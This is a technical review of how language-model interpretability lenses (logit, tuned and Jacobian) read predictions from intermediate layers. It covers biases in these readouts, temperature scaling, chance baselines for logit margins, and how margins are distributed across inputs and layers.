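Some neurons seem to affect the output mainly by rescaling it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last MLP, which have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect on them. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

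Stolfo and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons act through normalisation. They fixed one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, its error at predicting the next token, once with the normalisation scale free to respond and once with it frozen. Freezing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

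One of them, neuron 2378, is especially active in repeated text, where the model can confidently predict the next word by copying. When researchers duplicated 100-token passages and capped the neuron's activation at its average for the first copy, the entropy of the predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. Similar neurons exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

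Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, interprets some of the same neurons differently. In this account, neurons 2123 and 2910 belong to a group of five that push GPT-2 Small towards common words such as "the" and "and". The group supplies about half of the MLP's output, by vector length, on tokens where neuron 2123 fires strongly, yet removing it worsens perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.2%. Such a large output with so little effect on predictions would also be expected if the neurons wrote mostly in directions that the unembedding doesn't read.

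These neurons are in the last layer, so an intermediate readout leaves out their effect. Two inputs can have equal margins just before the last layer and different margins in the output, which is one form of late confidence correction.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which directly raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. If a neuron adds $c$ times that logarithm to each logit, the margin of token A over token B changes by $c\log(f_A/f_B)$, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two tokens' frequencies. With $c = 0.5$ and A 100 times as common as B, the margin rises by 2.3. Unlike rescaling, this can change which token ranks first.

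### Bias in the logit lens

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2, but it failed on several models released soon afterwards. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The residual stream starts out as the vector for the input token, so a readout may just return that token. In that case, a large margin reflects the token the model has just read rather than its eventual prediction.

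Even where the lens gave plausible tokens, it was systematically biased towards some of them. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions, both under the lens and in the final output, and compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. An unbiased lens would give a divergence of zero. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, they found a divergence of 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other.

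A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens gives the tokens the model predicts, on a weighted geometric average, a sixteenth of the probability they should have. Margins are measured in natural-log units, in which 4 to 5 bits is 2.8 to 3.5, enough to reverse many leads. If a lens adds an offset $b_v$ to the logit of each token $v$ at some layer, the margin between any tokens $A$ and $B$ at that layer includes $b_A - b_B$ for every input. Belrose and colleagues point out that such a bias is also irrational in a forecaster. Anyone who knew its direction could win bets against the lens without looking at the text.

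They suggest two causes. First, the logit lens sets the output of all remaining layers to zero, but if those layers add a similar vector on most inputs, the unembedding may depend on it. Second, the coordinates drift. Vectors vary in less similar ways the further apart their layers are, and a few coordinates with very large values can appear or disappear from one layer to the next. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation from then on.

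### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both causes with an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The constant stands in for the average output of the missing layers, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Each layer has its own map, while the normalisation and unembedding remain the model's own. Training starts from the logit lens, with $A_\ell$ as the identity and $b_\ell$ as zero, and minimises the average KL divergence between the final distribution and the readout:

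$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell)\big].$$

Training a lens requires no labeled data, because the target is the model's own output. Belrose and colleagues trained each lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The readouts had much less bias and lower perplexity than those of the logit lens across the models they tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. A lens also transfers between related models. When they applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA, the KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained for Vicuna.

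The objective also changes what a margin means. The readout with the lowest possible average divergence gives each token its average final probability over all inputs that share the same vector. Suppose a vector leads to a final distribution of 90% "Paris" and 10% "city" in half of its contexts and the reverse in the other half, which is possible because later layers also bring in information from other positions. The best readout is 50% each, with a margin of 0, although the final margin always favors one of the tokens by 2.2. A small tuned-lens margin can therefore mean either that the final margin will be small or that the vector doesn't determine which token the final distribution will favor.

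An affine map only approximates this ideal. Its probabilities estimate the model's final distribution, so they are closer to a measure of agreement with the model's final output than of correctness.

Balogh compared the two lenses at every layer of GPT-2 Small, on 204,800 tokens from Wikipedia articles. The table shows how often each lens's top token was the actual next token, with the layers numbered from 1 to 12.

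| Readout after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens is more accurate than the logit lens at every layer but the last, where the two are identical. The difference is largest after layer 7, at 8.2 percentage points, so switching to the tuned lens there turns the truth margin from negative to positive on at least 8.2% of tokens. After layer 1, the tuned lens is about as accurate as the logit lens five layers later. From layer 9 on, it is about as accurate as the logit lens one layer later.

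With the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first after at least one layer at 47% of positions, eight points more than after the final layer. Some of that difference is probably luck, since any of the 13 readouts at each position could be right by chance.

A lens can become more accurate without getting more information out of each vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. When they removed the constant $b_\ell$, its readouts became almost the same as the logit lens's. The early improvement therefore came from adding the same vector to every input. Such a constant can correct the average probabilities, for example by favouring common words, but it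 doesn't help to distinguish one input from another, so a margin that comes from it reflects only a base rate. Balogh did not test whether this also holds for GPT-2.

### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens estimates the model's final prediction at the same position. The Jacobian lens, designed by Gurnee and colleagues, instead estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

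A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of a final vector per small change in one coordinate of the vector at layer $\ell$. The researchers compute these slopes by backpropagation, the method that training also uses to trace effects backwards through a network. They do this for the final vector at the same position $t$ and at every later position $t'$, and average over positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

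$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect is measured on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which slightly improved the readouts. If $J_\ell$ is the identity, the formula gives the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the formula has no added constant and is not fitted to match the model's predictions.

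In one experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly" while silently working out 3² − 2. At the fragment "ook" in the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" at successively later layers. It gave "edly", the token the model produced next, only in the last few layers. Judged by agreement with the model's output, "seven" is an error, although it is the right answer to the calculation. On ordinary text, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since they did not design the lens for prediction.

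In their survey, Barez and colleagues also distinguish the logit lens and tuned lens, which mainly estimate the next token, from the Jacobian lens, which describes influence on the output. A large Jacobian-lens margin for "seven" over "eight" is evidence that the vector disposes the model to output "seven" in some context, though not necessarily as the next token.

Even as a measure of influence, the score can mislead, because it is an average over contexts. Suppose a one-unit step along some direction raises the margin of "Austin" over "Dallas" by 4 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the others. Leaving normalisation aside, the score is 2, though the step doesn't raise the margin by 2 in any context.

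Normalisation also removes the overall scale of $J_\ell$, so $\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$ would be exactly the same if every entry of $J_\ell$ were a hundred times smaller. The logits therefore don't show whether the vectors at a layer have a strong or a weak average effect on the output. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readouts are mostly noise, but the softmax still turns them into definite probabilities. *REVEAL* (2026) also notes that the slope of the normalisation depends on the context, so averaging the effects on the residual vector is not the same as averaging the effects on the logits. A Jacobian-lens margin is therefore not the average change in the final margin.

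To test for a single concept, Gurnee and colleagues often skip the normalisation and take the dot product of $h_\ell$ with the row of $W_U J_\ell$ for that concept's token. This keeps the size of the effect, but any threshold for it applies to only one layer. The estimate of $J_\ell$ also depends on choices such as whether to take the mean or the median over prompts. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the J++-lens, a later variant by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, keeps one matrix per layer but estimates it differently. Margins from different versions of the lens are therefore not interchangeable.

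The Jacobian lens resembles a predictor when the model is about to give its answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model named the item, the lens's ranking of ten candidates typically correlated strongly with their ranking in the output, and the correlation was stronger at later layers.

### Does the tuned lens skip steps?

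The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so it may show an answer at layers where the model is still computing an earlier step. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a question with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. They suggest that the tuned lens infers from early signals what kind of token will come next, then picks the most likely token of that kind.

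A larger test used six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens ranked the concepts highest on all six, and the tuned lens did worse overall than the logit lens. On the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens found almost none of the concepts. The test's design put the tuned lens at a disadvantage, since none of the concepts was the next token. The result on the multi-step questions is less open to this objection. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

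The contrast Gurnee and colleagues draw between the tuned lens's correlational objective and their own causal one is weaker than it sounds. By Stein's lemma, the average slope of a smooth function over Gaussian inputs equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, with corrections for non-Gaussian data and nonlinear layers. Belrose and colleagues also have causal evidence for the tuned lens. They found that the directions with the most influence on its readouts tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too.

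How much the objection matters depends on how the margin is used. An engineer who wants to stop computing early only needs to know that the output is predictable, not whether the model has finished its reasoning. But a researcher looking for the layer where the model reaches "red" could pick one that is too early by trusting a large tuned-lens margin.

### Lens choice with two candidates

Much of the trouble with the logit lens comes from competition across the whole vocabulary, so a comparison of two fixed answers might depend less on which lens is used. Chlenski and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tracked the margin of "true" over "false" through the layers of five open models as the models answered questions about short passages. The models' margins agreed little in the early layers and began to agree about halfway through. These results changed little when they replaced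 the logit lens with tuned lenses trained on similar questions.

This check was exploratory, with one training run and 100 test prompts. Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement with $r^2$, the squared correlation between two models' margins. This statistic cannot detect the most relevant kind of change, because it stays the same if every margin at a layer doubles or rises by 3. A tuned lens could therefore alter the size and even the sign of the margins without affecting $r^2$. The result supports using the logit lens to rank inputs within a layer, but it doesn't show that a margin of 2 means the same thing under both lenses or at two depths.

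The same experiment produced an uninformative margin. In all five models, the readout of the input embedding, before any layer had run, substantially favored "true" or "false". At that point the vector represents only the prompt's last token, a marker that is the same for every question, so the margin is a property of the vocabulary and contains no information about the passage.

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the choice of lens made a large difference when researchers fed images into a language model and compared the readouts for "dog" and "cat" at each image patch. Under the logit lens, "dog" often beat "cat" on patches showing a cat until about layer 45, because the lens was biased toward "dog" whatever the picture. It didn't separate dogs from cats reliably until about layer 50, whereas the Jacobian lens separated them from the first layer.

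The test used only six pictures of each animal, and the outcome was different for three Qwen models. In those models, the Jacobian lens separated the animals weakly or only in the last layers, and the logit lens did better late in the network. Restricting the readout to two candidates excludes the others but leaves the offset between those two, and no lens corrects that offset best in every model.

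### What the logits leave out

A readout also discards most of what the vector contains, whichever lens produces it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much survives in models that answer questions about images. They asked each model whether a certain object was in a picture and trained linear probes to recover other facts about the picture from the model's internal state. Some probes used the full vector at a layer, some used the tuned-lens logits of "yes" and "no" from all layers together, and some used the same two logits from the last layer alone. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, some with added noise or blur.

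| What the probe predicts | No information | Full vector, best layer | Yes/no logits, all layers | Yes/no logits, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of noise or blur (error) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Colour of the object in question (accuracy) | 12% | 85% | 62% | 14% |
| Number of other objects (error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.78 |

The last layer's two logits retain almost no information about colour, but a yes/no answer doesn't need it. Noise matters more for confidence because it changes the models' answers. On these scenes, the error in predicting noise from the top two logits is 0.77 to 0.78 for all three models, not far below the 1.00 of a probe with no information. On photographs, it ranges from 0.62 to 0.89. Fedzechkina and colleagues, by contrast, write that the top two logits predict noise with high accuracy. With these errors, a user who saw only the final margin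 could hardly tell that the picture was blurred.

The yes/no logits from all layers reveal the noise almost perfectly, so they contain information that the last layer's yes/no logits lack. A margin from a single layer may be less informative, because the probe combined two logits from each of more than 30 layers. It also received the two logits separately, so it could use the level each pair shares, which a margin cancels. The advantage comes partly from the number of logits. When the probe used equally many logits from the last layer, drawn from the whole vocabulary, it recovered the noise about as well (an error of 0.05) and the colour better (85%).

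### One temperature per layer

The simplest way to make margins comparable between layers is to divide each layer's logits by a constant, its temperature:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(z_\ell / T_\ell).$$

Temperature scaling divides every margin at layer $\ell$ by a temperature $T_\ell$. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Researchers choose the $T_\ell$ that maximizes the average log-probability of the observed outcomes on texts not used to fit the lens.

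The temperature can be fitted to how often a layer agrees with the final output or to how often it is correct, and the two fits give different temperatures. Suppose a layer chooses between two candidates with a margin of 2 on every input, which implies a confidence of 88%. If its choice matches the final output 80% of the time, the margin should be $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, which requires a temperature of 1.44. If its choice is correct only 60% of the time, the margin should be 0.41, which requires a temperature of 4.9.

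Temperature corrects the average scale of a layer's logits, which a tuned lens cannot set directly. Multiplying both $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ by 10 has no effect, because normalisation cancels the factor. To lower all its margins together, a tuned lens has to add length in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, as entropy neurons do.

A temperature rescales all logits uniformly, so it doesn't change the top tokens or the order of inputs by margin. It therefore cannot improve a rule such as "accept the half of the readouts with the largest margins". It also cannot remove a bias toward "dog" over "cat", but subtracting the layer's average margin for that pair over a balanced set of inputs would. At a layer with no usable information, the best temperature is very high and makes all tokens almost equally likely. This is appropriate for two balanced candidates, but for a whole vocabulary,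 word frequencies alone would give a better guess.

A single temperature per layer also cannot undo a rescaling that differs between inputs. Suppose two inputs both have a margin of 5.2 just before the last layer. For the first input, entropy neurons in the last layer add the unread component from the earlier example, and the final margin falls to 2.0. For the second, those neurons are inactive, and the margin stays at 5.2. A temperature of 1.6 turns both intermediate margins into 3.25, which is too high for the first input and too low for the second. Correcting both would require a separate temperature for each input, which the researcher would have to predict from something other than the margin.

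## How margins are distributed across inputs and layers

A top-two margin is never negative, so its average is above zero even at a layer whose readouts are meaningless. To judge whether a margin of 2 is large, a researcher needs to know how large margins get by chance and how much they vary across inputs.

### Margins of random logits

Suppose a layer holds no information, and its $V$ logits are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The top-two margin then roughly follows an exponential distribution, with mean

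$$\mathbb{E}[m] \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\ln V}}.$$

For $V = 50{,}000$ tokens, $s/\sqrt{2\ln V}$ is $0.215s$. The exponential shape comes from the far tail of the normal distribution. Near the highest draw, each further step of $s/\sqrt{2\ln V}$ cuts the expected number of draws beyond that point by a factor of about 2.7. The probability that the highest draw leads the second by a given amount falls at the same rate as that amount grows, wherever the second lies.

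*Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) derives the limiting joint distribution of the two largest draws, from which the exponential gap follows. *Extreme value statistics of strongly correlated systems* (2019), a doctoral thesis, gives an exact formula for any finite number of draws. For 50,000 normal draws, the exact mean gap is $0.226s$, so the approximation is about 5% too low.

Half of these chance margins are below $0.15s$, and one in twenty is above $0.64s$. The probability of a margin larger than $x$ is about $e^{-x\sqrt{2\ln V}/s}$. A margin above 2 would therefore occur by chance once in about 11,000 inputs if $s = 1$, but once in 22 if $s = 3$. This makes a margin hard to judge without knowing the spread of the other logits.

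Chance margins also depend on the number of candidates. The table gives the exact average margin for normal draws, where $s$ is the spread among the candidates.

| Candidates | Average top-two margin |
|---|---|
| 2 | $1.13s$ |
| 4 | $0.73s$ |
| 20 | $0.46s$ |
| 50,000 | $0.23s$ |
| 256,000 | $0.21s$ |

When the scores have the same spread, the margin expected by chance is more than three times as large for a readout restricted to the letters A to D as for a readout over 50,000 tokens.

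### How real logits differ from the baseline

Real logits cannot be independent. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that a matrix of logit vectors from any number of inputs has rank at most the length of the residual vector. In the largest GPT-2, 50,257 logits are computed from only 1,600 numbers. Tokens with similar rows in the unembedding have logits that rise and fall together, so "Paris" without a leading space may score almost as high as "Paris" with one, making the margin unusually small. Having fewer independent competitors increases the margin, but only slightly. If only 1,000 tokens effectively competed, the approximate mean would rise from $0.215s$ to $0.27s$.

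The shape of the upper tail matters much more. *Top-nσ* (2024) describes most of a model's logits as normally distributed noise, with a separate group of informative tokens. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) found that a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, fits GPT-2's logits better than a normal distribution. Independent draws from that distribution would have an average top-two margin of about $2.5s$, eleven times the normal baseline. But this margin is not a "no information" baseline, because GPT-2's highest final logits partly reflect which tokens fit the text.

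Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the final logits of ten models as they read ten books, and found that the top 2,000 closely follow

$$z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \log r,$$

where $r$ is a token's rank. Random logits follow nearly the same law. In the exponential approximation, the average gap between ranks $k$ and $k+1$ is $1/k$ times the average top-two margin, and these gaps add up to roughly a logarithm. What differs is the slope $\alpha$. It is about 0.2 in an untrained Pythia model, 0.3 for normal draws and 1.4 to 1.7 in the trained models.

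Narashiman and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to learned structure. Their random baselines match each model's vocabulary size, but the slope for normal draws also grows in proportion to their standard deviation. Draws with five times the standard deviation would also have a slope of 1.5, so the steeper slope could come from either learned structure or larger logits.

A slope of 1.5 suggests top-two margins of roughly 1 to 1.5, but the fit hardly constrains the first two ranks. For Llama-3.2-1B, the typical error is 0.13 logits per rank. Over 2,000 ranks, the top logit alone could still lie nearly 6 logits above the line. The results cover only the final layer.

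At early layers, the lens's own bias may be a bigger problem than chance. A token that the lens favours can lead by a wide margin on every input, and the layer would then wrongly appear informative when compared with the random baseline. A better baseline is the margin on an input with nothing to answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe a method of this kind for final outputs, contextual calibration, which replaces the question with "N/A" to find which answers the model favours regardless of content.

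### Accuracy is the share of positive truth margins

A readout is right exactly when the correct token outscores every other candidate. Leaving ties aside, a layer's accuracy is therefore the share of inputs with a positive truth margin:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\ell = P(t_\ell > 0).$$

Replacing the correct token with the model's final output token gives agreement instead. In both cases, only the sign of each input's margin counts.

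If the truth margins at a layer follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, accuracy depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. The table shows four hypothetical layers.

| Mean truth margin | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 2 | 4 | 69% |
| 2 | 6 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% |

Doubling the first layer's logits gives the second layer's. This doubles the average margin but doesn't change any margin's sign, so accuracy stays at 69%. The third layer has a higher average margin than the first but lower accuracy, and the fourth has the lowest average margin and the highest accuracy. A rising average margin therefore does not imply rising accuracy. This is also true when margins aren't normally distributed. For example, three inputs with truth margins of 9, −1 and −1 average 2.3 with one right answer, while margins of 1, 1 and −1 average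 0.3 with two.

The average top-two margin is even weaker evidence, because confident wrong predictions raise it as much as confident correct ones. With two candidates, if the correct one leads by 3 on half the inputs and the wrong one leads by 3 on the other half, the average top-two margin is 3 but the average truth margin is 0.

Quantiles of the truth margin relate to accuracy more directly than its average does. The median is positive when accuracy is above 50% and negative when accuracy is below 50%. GPT-2 Small predicts the actual next word less than half of the time, so its median is negative even at the final layer. In Balogh's test, the model's accuracy rose by 5 to 6 percentage points per layer in the fastest phase, a net change of about one token in 18 from wrong to right at each layer. Any change in the average margin could therefore have come largely from tokens whose margins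 stayed on the same side of zero.

Few studies publish the quantiles. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) does, although for a different kind of readout, a trained classifier at each layer. It gives box plots of the probability of the correct label at the first 12 of BERT-large's 24 layers on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Because there are only two labels, the truth margin always rises with the probability of the correct one, so the median and quartiles of the probabilities convert exactly into those of the margins, although the average does not.

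In the first three layers, most probabilities of the correct answer are near 0.5, so their truth margins are near zero. Most then rise, but at layer 4 about 12% of the inputs have a probability below 0.3. Their truth margins are below −0.85, so the classifier favours the wrong answer by more than 7 to 3. An average over the layer would show the general improvement but not these errors.

### Inputs that settle at different depths

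At a middle layer, the top token has often settled for some inputs but will still change for others. Suppose that margins average 0.5 before the top token settles and 6 afterwards, and that 40% of inputs have settled by some layer. The average margin at that layer is 2.7, which may be far from the margin of any input. The lower quartile is near 0.5 and the upper quartile near 6, so reporting both would reveal the two groups.

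If another 10% of inputs settle at the next layer, the average margin rises to 3.25, although the other 90% of margins haven't changed. Over a dozen layers, these jumps produce a smooth curve in the average, just as if every input's margin had grown a little at each layer.

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) applied the logit lens to text generated by six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters and recorded the layer at which each token settled, called its saturation layer. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. In five models the mean settling depth was below the median, which Hu attributes to a thin tail of tokens that settle early.

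Three quarters of the way through the layers, about two thirds of Llama's tokens had settled, but only 15% of gpt-oss-20B's. Averages at the same relative depth would therefore mix settled and unsettled tokens in very different proportions for the two models. Some of Llama's early settling may come from repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Hu always took the most probable token and used no chat format, which can make models repeat themselves. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B used only 45 distinct tokens.

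A settled top token can still have a small margin, because the saturation layer depends only on which token ranks first. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a token settles only when the whole distribution is close to the final one. A token that first ranks top at 40% probability and later rises to 95% settles later under this definition than under Hu's. Hu saved the 256 highest probabilities at every layer, so every top-two margin could be calculated, but the published histogram shows saturation depth rather than margins.

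### The Hard Decision Layer

In some cases, nearly all inputs settle at the same layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested four models on four multiple-choice datasets, with 100 questions from each dataset and four options per question. At every layer, they ranked the option letters by logit and averaged the rank of the letter that the model finally chose. Their "Hard Decision Layer" is the one where this average rank, $\bar r$, falls the most:

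$$\ell_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell\,(\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell).$$

The paper's text describes a fall, but its formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would select the largest rise. For each model, the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the rank on one dataset.

| Model and dataset | Hard Decision Layer | Rank just before | Rank at that layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
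|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 2.42 ± 1.07 | 1.01 ± 0.10 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QASC | 18 of 32 | 2.35 ± 1.01 | 1.42 ± 0.62 | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 20 of 32 | 1.97 ± 1.08 | 1.36 ± 0.66 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, SuperGPQA | 33 of 40 | 2.12 ± 1.18 | 1.74 ± 1.05 | 27% | 36% | 41% |

If the letters were ordered randomly, the final choice's rank would average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.12, and Qwen is close to that at layer 24. At layer 25, the mean over 100 questions is 1.01, so the final choice must rank first on 99 of them and second on the other. This is strong evidence that the change happens at the same layer across individual questions, because the average could not fall so far in one layer if the answers settled at many different layers.

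The other models' steps are less complete. The mean and standard deviation of the final choice's rank for Llama on QASC imply that it ranked first on 63 to 65 of the 100 questions, so it did not yet rank first on about a third of them. Granite's ranks on SuperGPQA are spread almost as widely at the Hard Decision Layer as before it, which indicates a mixture of questions where the final choice already ranks first and questions where it does not.

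The definition uses averages over a dataset and picks the layer with the largest fall. Some layer always has the largest fall, so the definition gives a layer for any model, however gradually the questions settle. The evidence for a shared decision is therefore the size of the fall and the spread that remains. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report that fine-tuning does not move the layer, but in Llama the layer moved from 23 to 18 on SuperGPQA. This could happen if two layers had falls of similar size.

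The accuracies are harder to interpret than the ranks. One table caption describes them as averages over all layers before the Hard Decision Layer and all layers from it onwards, while another describes the same numbers as values at the two neighbouring layers. The two averages would differ even if accuracy rose gradually. For Qwen on CommonsenseQA, it hardly matters which caption is correct, because 99 of the 100 answers at layer 25 match the final ones, so accuracy there must be within a point of the final 86%.

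The study also measures ranks rather than margins. Suppose the margin, the logit of the model's final choice minus that of the highest-scoring alternative, rises from −0.1 to 0.1 at layer 25 on every question. The ranks would show the same sharp step if the margin rose from −10 to 10, although in the first case the two logits would be nearly equal both before and after the step.

The candidate labels also affect the result. When the options were labelled with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy on QASC was 57% after layer 25 and 77% after the final layer. With letters, it was 70% and 72%. Fewer answers to the same questions seem to have settled by layer 25 when the labels were Roman numerals. The step was less pronounced on open-ended maths problems, where the model writes out a solution, than on multiple-choice questions.

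### Three shapes of margin trajectory

Plotting each input separately avoids the problem of averages. Sakib and colleagues did this for the Yes/No margins of Llama-3.1-8B on hospital discharge summaries, covering 16 diseases. They drew one line per document across the layers and turned the lines so that the model's preferred answer always pointed upwards. They then compared the margin at an early layer with the margin at the last one and distinguished three shapes:

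- "Growing conviction": both layers favour the same answer, and the size of the margin grows by more than a threshold, usually 0.5.
- "Static conviction": both layers favour the same answer, but the margin grows by less than the threshold or shrinks.
- "Internal conflict": the two layers favour different answers.

The early layer varies widely between documents, even within one task. The method places it two layers before the first sharp fall in the entropy of the two answers, which marks the first clear preference. In Llama the early layer ranged from 10 to 19, with a median of 14. In Qwen3-8B it ranged from 10 to 29, with a median of 10. The method allows no value below 10, so at least half of Qwen's documents were at this limit, and some of those may have shown a preference earlier.

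The paper reports how often the method took each of three actions, but not how often each shape occurs. The method strengthened the early preference when conviction grew, opposed it when conviction was static and the early answer was "Yes", and otherwise left the prediction unchanged.

| Dataset | Strengthen | Oppose | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 47% | 13% | 40% |
| PubMedQA | 67% | 12% | 21% |

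The first column shows the share of cases with growing conviction. The last column combines internal conflict with static margins that favoured "No". On the discharge summaries, internal conflict therefore accounts for at most 40% of cases, and static conviction for 13% to 53%. On PubMedQA, internal conflict accounts for at most 21%, and static conviction for 12% to 33%.

Sakib and colleagues also plotted right and wrong answers separately. The two lines nearly coincide when conviction grows and overlap completely under internal conflict. They differ only in the static group, where right answers gain more conviction in later layers than wrong ones. Averaging right and wrong answers across all three groups would blur this difference.

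"Right" and "wrong" refer to the answer the model generated, which doesn't always match the sign of its last margin. For most of the wrong answers with growing conviction, the trajectory favoured the correct answer. This may be because the prompt also allowed the answer "Questionable", which a Yes/No margin leaves out. For these documents, the share of positive truth margins at the last layer doesn't measure the accuracy of the model's answers.

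The shapes contain some useful information. Using them to correct Llama's answers on the summaries fixed 17.7% of its errors and made 1.3% of its right answers wrong. Applying the correction to every document regardless of shape raised the share of correct "Yes" answers it made wrong from 0.1% to 6.4%. The method still did more harm than good for five of the 16 diseases.

### Long contexts and the position of the evidence

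The layer at which a model settles on an answer can depend on the text around the question. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) gave a model questions along with several documents, only one of which contained the answer. For each position of that document among the others, Kongmanee used the logit lens to find the layer where the correct token first ranked highest and the layer where it became final.

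With long contexts, the average gap between the layer where the correct token first appeared and the layer where it became final was smallest when the relevant document was at the beginning or end. When the document was in the middle, the correct token first appeared at a similar depth or earlier, but took many more layers to become final. The delay therefore depends on where the evidence is in a long context, and the results don't show that length alone causes it.

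Kongmanee reports only means over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals. An average gap of three layers could mean that every question took three layers, or that one in ten took thirty and the rest took none. The interval doesn't distinguish these cases because it measures the precision of the mean across runs, not the variation between questions. The gap is defined only for questions whose final answer was correct, and the model answered fewer questions correctly when the document was in the middle, so the averages for different positions cover different sets of questions.

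### What a study should report

Reporting the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the margin at each layer would show most of what an average leaves out. For truth margins, the share above zero should accompany the percentiles because it equals the accuracy. A distribution of saturation layers or a sample of individual trajectories would show whether the same inputs stay in the lower tail from layer to layer, which percentiles don't show.

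*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, reports both individual cases and group curves. One plot shows, for each case, the depth at which support for the sign the model wrote is strongest. Most points are in the last quarter of the network. The study then checks whether each early point is a real early decision or an artefact of the metric, which would be impossible with group curves alone.

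Each set of results also needs to list the exact candidate tokens, including variants with and without a leading space, and any answers that the prompt allows but the margin leaves out. The standard deviation of the candidates' logits at each layer would let readers compare the margins with the random baseline.

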